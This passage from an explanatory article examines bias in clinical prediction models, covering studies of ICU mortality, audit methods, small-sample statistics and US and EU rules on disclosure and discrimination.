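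*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this view. It compares death rates after admission to intensive care between Indigenous and other patients in about a million Australian admissions, and between Black and white patients at a Boston hospital. It then uses a causal model to split each difference into parts. The table gives the minority group's rate minus the majority's, in percentage points.

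| Source of the difference | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex, plus socioeconomic status in Australia | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Chronic illness, diagnosis and severity | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Remaining effect of group | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | +0.4 | −0.8 |

Overall, Indigenous patients fared slightly worse than others, and Black patients slightly better. But each component of the gap had the same sign in both countries. Minority patients were younger, which lowered their risk, and in worse health, which raised it. Among patients with otherwise similar records, minority patients were more likely to survive.

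Plečko and colleagues think poor access to primary care explains this last result. People who can't see a family doctor may end up in intensive care with conditions that earlier treatment would have prevented, so minority patients in intensive care include more who are likely to recover. In Australia, Indigenous people were almost three times as likely as others to enter intensive care for a medical rather than a surgical reason. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but it accounts for both the group's poor health and its apparently good survival.

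A model trained on these records could learn that Indigenous patients are at lower risk than others with the same recorded illness. If a hospital used it to decide who needed close monitoring, Indigenous patients might get less monitoring. A developer could adjust the model, but that would not improve access to family doctors. The researchers responded with a system that tracks where Indigenous Australians use intensive care unusually often, which could help health services decide where to improve primary care.

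The objection is weaker as an argument against distinguishing the stages, because one social cause can produce faults that need different repairs. The label in the US care programme, for example, could be corrected before access to care improved. Waiting for society to change would have left sicker Black patients without places in the programme.

The two positions also make different predictions. The same groups mostly lose at every stage, as they would if one inequality caused everything, but there are exceptions. Men and people over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates in the NIH X-rays, and teams of language models rated patients described as Black as more urgent than identical patients described as white. Some faults, such as an oximeter's misreadings on dark skin, are also partly physical, although social choices affected how manufacturers tested the devices.

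People who accept a social explanation can still support technical repairs. In a reply to critics about bias in radiology, Pot and Prainsack support better representation of disadvantaged groups in datasets as a means to improve the health of all patients, not as an end in itself.

The stages are the better guide to what a hospital should repair first in a faulty model, though the social explanation is more useful for judging whether the repair will last. If the group disadvantaged by a bad label also has fewer clinics and fewer tests, the next model will probably fail the same patients in some other way. The hospital may then do more good by spending some of the money set aside for improving models on a clinic.

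## Audits across the pipeline: methods, practice and law

Before a hospital can decide whether to repair a model or pay for a clinic, it has to know what is wrong with the model. Most people investigate this by running a subgroup audit on data from past patients. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) covers 467 studies from a search that ended in September 2024. All of them used past data, 66.0% used only public datasets, and 93.1% measured fairness by comparing groups.

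### What the usual audit can see

Past records can support a sound audit. The researchers who exposed the cost-based score for care programmes used them, and had patients' laboratory results as well as their bills, so they could check the label against a better measure. Auditors who use a public dataset usually have to accept the labels that come with it. The patients' doctors also probably had no model to consult, so the data contain no record of staff answering or ignoring alerts.

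With such data, an audit can reveal that a model learned too little about a small group, or that a threshold suits men better than women. It will miss illnesses that doctors left unrecorded in both the training and the test data. It also can't show that nobody built a model for a particular disease.

Only 12 of the 467 studies included clinicians in experiments on how a model affects decisions, and Liu and colleagues found little work on fairness while a model is being introduced into care. Of the 435 studies that compared groups, 14 checked calibration. Of all the studies, 55.9% considered race or ethnicity and 51.6% considered sex or gender, but researchers seldom looked at groups defined by more than one trait, such as older Black women.

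Clinicians took part in only 33 studies, although they can use medical knowledge to spot a fault in a tool's inputs before anyone calculates an error rate. One example in the review is MELD, a score that ranks patients who need a liver transplant. It uses creatinine to measure kidney function, and women typically have less creatinine than men. A woman whose kidneys are as badly damaged as a man's can therefore get a lower score and be less likely to receive a liver.

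The review covers published papers in English, so it can't show what hospitals check privately. Its findings also reflect which fields interest fairness researchers. An earlier review had found about 200 studies of AI in oral health by 2020, but Liu and colleagues found only one study of that AI's fairness.

### Who holds the evidence

An audit of the whole pipeline needs different evidence at each stage.

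| Stage | Question | Evidence needed | Who usually holds it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Which needs lack a model, and what will staff do with predictions? | Illness in each group, and a list of tools and their uses | Hospitals and public health agencies | Illness that nobody records |
| Data collection | Who is absent, and whose readings are wrong? | Counts of patients and blank fields, and more accurate measurements | Whoever collected the data | Errors that no available instrument can detect |
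| Outcome definition | Does the label mean the same thing in every group? | Scores, several measures of health, and new tests of people recorded as healthy | Hospitals and insurers | A flaw that all the measures share |
| Model building | Would another reasonable model have a smaller gap? | Rival models trained on the same data | The developer | A fault in the label they all learned |
| Deployment | Who gets a prediction, an alert and help? | Logs of staff responses, and outcomes before and after launch | The hospital | Other changes made at the same time |

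No single organisation has everything a full audit needs. A company that sells a model can compare it with rival versions, but it may never learn which alerts nurses ignored. The hospital can find that out but can't retrain the model. Unless a contract or a law makes them share what they know, each can complete only part of the audit.

### Checklists for the whole pipeline

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) presents a checklist for use before a hospital adopts a model. The user defines what the model predicts and how staff will use it, gathers the published evidence, and then answers 11 questions about six possible sources of bias. The questions include whether some features are missing more often in one group and whether staff might interpret the same output differently for different patients.

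The team tried the checklist on four readmission models: LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and the Johns Hopkins ACG system. They imagined a hospital worried about unfairness to Black and low-income patients. They found no study that had compared any of the models' performance across racial or income groups, although the models had been available for more than a decade. All four also predicted readmission, which depends on access to a hospital as well as on illness.

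The checklist revealed a problem with ACG that a subgroup audit on the original data would miss. ACG's developers used insurance claims, which record a prescription only when the patient collects the medicine. Many hospitals run the model on their own records, which include every prescription a doctor writes. Suppose doctors prescribe a heart drug to 100 white and 100 Black patients, and 90 of the white patients and 75 of the Black patients collect it. Switching from claims to hospital records raises the number of recorded prescriptions by 11% for white patients and 33% for Black patients. The model's scores could then shift more for Black patients, even though nobody's health has changed.

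A checklist can't measure the size of a problem, and it can't always show the direction. Wang and colleagues note that Black patients are more likely to use emergency departments for routine care. Because LACE adds points for emergency visits, it could overstate their risk. But LACE also adds points for other illnesses, and patients with poor access to care may have fewer recorded diagnoses, which could make it understate their risk. Only data can show which effect is larger. The later study of hospital discharges in Florida found that LACE flagged a larger share of returning Black patients than of returning white patients, but it didn't show who had needed care and not received it.

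The 11 questions begin with the choice of label, so they would not lead a hospital to ask which health needs have no model. Other lists that start after somebody has decided what to build have the same gap.

Wang and colleagues drew partly on PROBAST, a 2019 tool for judging studies of prediction models. Its 2025 update, PROBAST+AI, also covers machine learning. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the patients and data, the features, the outcome and the analysis. In PROBAST, "risk of bias" mainly means that a study's design could have distorted its estimate of the model's performance, so a study can have a low risk of bias and still describe a model that serves one group badly. PROBAST+AI isn't designed to examine what staff do with a model's predictions.

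The medical algorithmic audit, a framework published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, uses a method from safety engineering. Auditors map how a system fits into care, list the ways it could fail and how serious each failure would be, and then test for those failures. One such audit examined a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays more accurately than the radiologists tested. The model made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, a problem that a comparison by race and sex alone could have missed.

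There is little evidence that such frameworks improve care. Wang and colleagues changed no model, and the hip fracture audit took place before clinical use. The clearest case of an audit leading to a better model is still the work on the US care programme, in which a new label removed most of the bias. Those researchers investigated one suspected fault in depth, with the maker's cooperation, so their result doesn't show that a general checklist would have worked as well.

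### Combined groups and small samples

A model can show fairly small gaps between men and women, and between Black and white patients, but do badly for one combination of race and sex. In the glaucoma study by Souligne and Subbian, sensitivity differed by 8 percentage points between Black and white patients and by 17 between women and men, but by 33 between the best and worst of the four combined groups. Sensitivity was lowest for white men, but among Black patients it was higher for men than for women.

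These figures come from small groups. For a sensitivity s measured on n ill patients, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

In the table, n is the number of patients in each group who had glaucoma surgery. The study does not report this number by group, so n is calculated on the assumption that 18.7% of each group had surgery, as in the whole cohort.

| Group | Patients tested | Assumed surgery cases | Sensitivity | Approximate 95% interval |
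|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 238 | 45 | 78% | 66% to 90% |
| Black men | 130 | 24 | 72% | 54% to 90% |
| Black women | 170 | 32 | 66% | 50% to 82% |
| White men | 247 | 46 | 45% | 31% to 59% |

For white men, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/46), or about 0.073. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 14 points either way. The same method gives a range of 14 to 52 points for the gap between white women and white men.

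That interval would be valid if someone had chosen the two groups in advance, but they stand out here because they had the highest and lowest results. With groups of these sizes, a model that worked equally well for everyone would still show an average gap of about 17 points between the best and worst results. The observed gap is larger, so under these assumptions chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The researchers' test with shuffled groups addressed the separate question of whether group still mattered after accounting for patients' other characteristics.

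Adding more characteristics quickly makes the groups too small. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and three income bands make 120 combinations. If a hospital has 1,000 patients with the disease, each group has about eight on average. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points would require about 246 such patients per group.

Souligne and Subbian left out groups with fewer than 20 patients. This avoids meaningless percentages, but it also removes the smallest groups from the results, and a reader could assume those groups had no problem. An auditor should at least list the excluded groups. Pooling data from several years or hospitals would help, as would choosing in advance a few combinations of patient characteristics that raise medical or social concerns.

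### What research teams check

Many US hospitals say in surveys that they have checked their models for bias, but their answers show little about how thorough the checks were. Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026) asked about methods in more detail in *From Awareness to Action*, a survey of 73 people in the Netherlands who work on machine learning in public health, including 20 at hospitals and 16 in government.

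| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Examine demographic variables | 53% |
| Discuss bias informally | 52% |
| Use fairness metrics | 14% |
| Get an external review | 11% |
| Do little or nothing to reduce bias | 72% |
| Do little or no monitoring of fairness | 81% |

Most respondents would accept at least a small loss of accuracy for a fairer model, which suggests some concern for fairness. But 51% said their organisation had no training programme on fairness, and none had learned about it through internal training. More than half named a lack of machine-learning expertise as an obstacle to using such models at all, and about two thirds named access to data. Altamirano and colleagues also blame incentives that reward accuracy over fairness.

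The respondents were volunteers describing their own work, so the percentages don't apply to all Dutch researchers. People interested in fairness may have been more likely to answer, so ordinary practice could be worse. The survey also covered research teams, so it can't show what a hospital does with a model it has bought.

A record of decisions can reveal problems that a test before launch would not. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, is running a pilot in which AI companies help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The companies earn part of their pay from the savings on refused requests. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved more than half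 of the requests that the AI had not. These totals do not show whether the mistakes fell more heavily on some groups, but the same records could if they included patients' characteristics.

### US rules on discrimination and disclosure

The main US rule on unfair tools is a 2024 regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It applies to organisations that receive federal health funding, which include nearly all hospitals. They must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support decisions about patients. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. The rule covers paper scores as well as machine learning.

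This duty suits the old kidney formulas, which included race, but is less suited to a fault in the label. The cost-based care score did not use race, so a hospital that checked for racial bias by looking for race among the inputs would have missed the fault. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would first have to discover the problem.

A second rule made software companies disclose information that hospitals could use to look for such faults. It applied to federally certified electronic record systems, which hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. The criterion in *Decision support interventions* (2025), from the health department's office for health information technology (ONC), required certified software to support a list of "source attributes" for each predictive tool. Nonalgorithmic counts 31 attributes, including who paid for the tool, how well it performs,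 and how its maker will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, whether it uses demographic or social data, and a description of its training and test data.

These disclosures covered more of the pipeline than those required by any other US rule. A hospital could compare the tool's output with what it wanted to know, or compare the patients in the training data with its own. But companies only had to describe their tools, so a company could comply by honestly describing a bad one.

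ONC is now removing the requirement. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, it proposed to drop 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and to "fully remove" the AI disclosures, often called model cards. The final rule drops only 14 criteria but still removes the model cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final rule also ends companies' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The disclosure duties remain in force until the change takes effect on December 28, 2026, the date given in GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

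The two rules depended on each other. In issuing the non-discrimination rule, the health department said it might consider what a developer had told a hospital about a tool's risks when judging whether the hospital's efforts were reasonable. Hospitals still have a duty to make reasonable efforts, but they lose a standard source of information for meeting it.

### Device review and the EU AI Act

The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis for its advice themselves. Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools inside record systems fall outside FDA review, which leaves the non-discrimination rule as the only federal protection.

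In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices describe their data and report performance for relevant groups of patients. Guidance does not bind companies the way a regulation does. Reuter (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, describes a discussion paper from August 2026 on the "unique risks" and potential benefits of generative AI. The discussion paper creates no new duties either.

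As written, the EU's AI Act goes further. Its high-risk systems include emergency triage software and many AI medical devices. Makers of these systems will have to examine their data for biases that could affect people's health or lead to discrimination, and use data that are sufficiently representative of the people the system is for. They will also have to design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. Hospitals will have to assign competent staff to oversee the system and keep its logs.

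Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, European medical device law applies, but the Act's specific duties on biased data do not.

| Rule | Who must act | Stages it mainly reaches | Status in early December 2026 |
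|---|---|---|---|
| US non-discrimination rule | Hospitals and others with federal health funding | Model building (inputs) and deployment | In force |
| US disclosure rule | Makers of certified record software | Intended use, data, outcome, model building and monitoring | Ends on December 28, 2026 |
| FDA device review | Makers of medical devices | Intended use, data and model building | In force, with non-binding guidance on AI |
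| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Makers and users | Data, model building and deployment | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

None of these rules deals with the neglect of a disease, because regulators can examine a tool's intended use only after somebody has built or bought it. Correcting that neglect is up to those who fund research and decide what to build.

### The case against heavier duties

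ONC gave partly practical reasons for dropping the disclosures. Clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, and the office argued that compliance costs discouraged investment. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. This argument has some merit, since no study has shown that model cards made care fairer.

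The hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety are more likely to read the cards than a nurse on a busy ward. Some people who commented on the proposal pointed this out, and most opposed removing the cards. Low use at the bedside is weak evidence of the cards' value to those staff. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, which removes or revises 20 other criteria, so it doesn't show what the disclosures cost. It is the present value of saving about $108 million a year indefinitely, discounted at 7%.

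Small hospitals have a stronger objection. A hospital that treats ten patients a year from some group with the disease in question would take about 25 years to see the 246 needed for a reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity. If a law made it publish the comparison every year, the results would be mostly noise. The company that sells the model could collect the same number in three months from 100 such hospitals. This favors putting more of the duty on the seller, but the US is moving it to the buyer. The hospital would still have to check its own equipment and whether staff respond to alerts, but it could do much of that without a statistician, by keeping a log and talking to staff.

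Audits by race are difficult when hospitals haven't recorded patients' race, and patients may have good reasons not to tell a hospital their ethnicity. Guessing it from names and addresses tends to hide unfairness. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80% in one group and 60% in another, and a fifth of the ill patients assigned to each group really belong to the other. The measured figures would be 76% and 64%, so a gap of 20 points would look like 12. A better approach is to ask a sample of patients, explain why, and keep their answers separate from their care. The EU AI Act allows developers to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. Auditors can still compare groups by age, sex or neighbourhood in the meantime, but this doesn't replace an audit by race.

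Heavy duties could also lead a hospital to drop a tool that helps everyone, just because it helps one group more. Regulators could reduce this risk by asking for the most evidence where an error does the most harm, and by requiring hospitals to compare a tool with the care it replaces.

For now, US hospitals that want the information on the model cards will have to ask for it in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic suggests requiring it at purchase and again with every update. Runquist provides sample clauses and a pre-purchase checklist, which should save small hospitals some legal work. A large hospital chain can refuse to sign without such terms, but a rural hospital that depends on a single supplier may have to accept whatever contract it gets.
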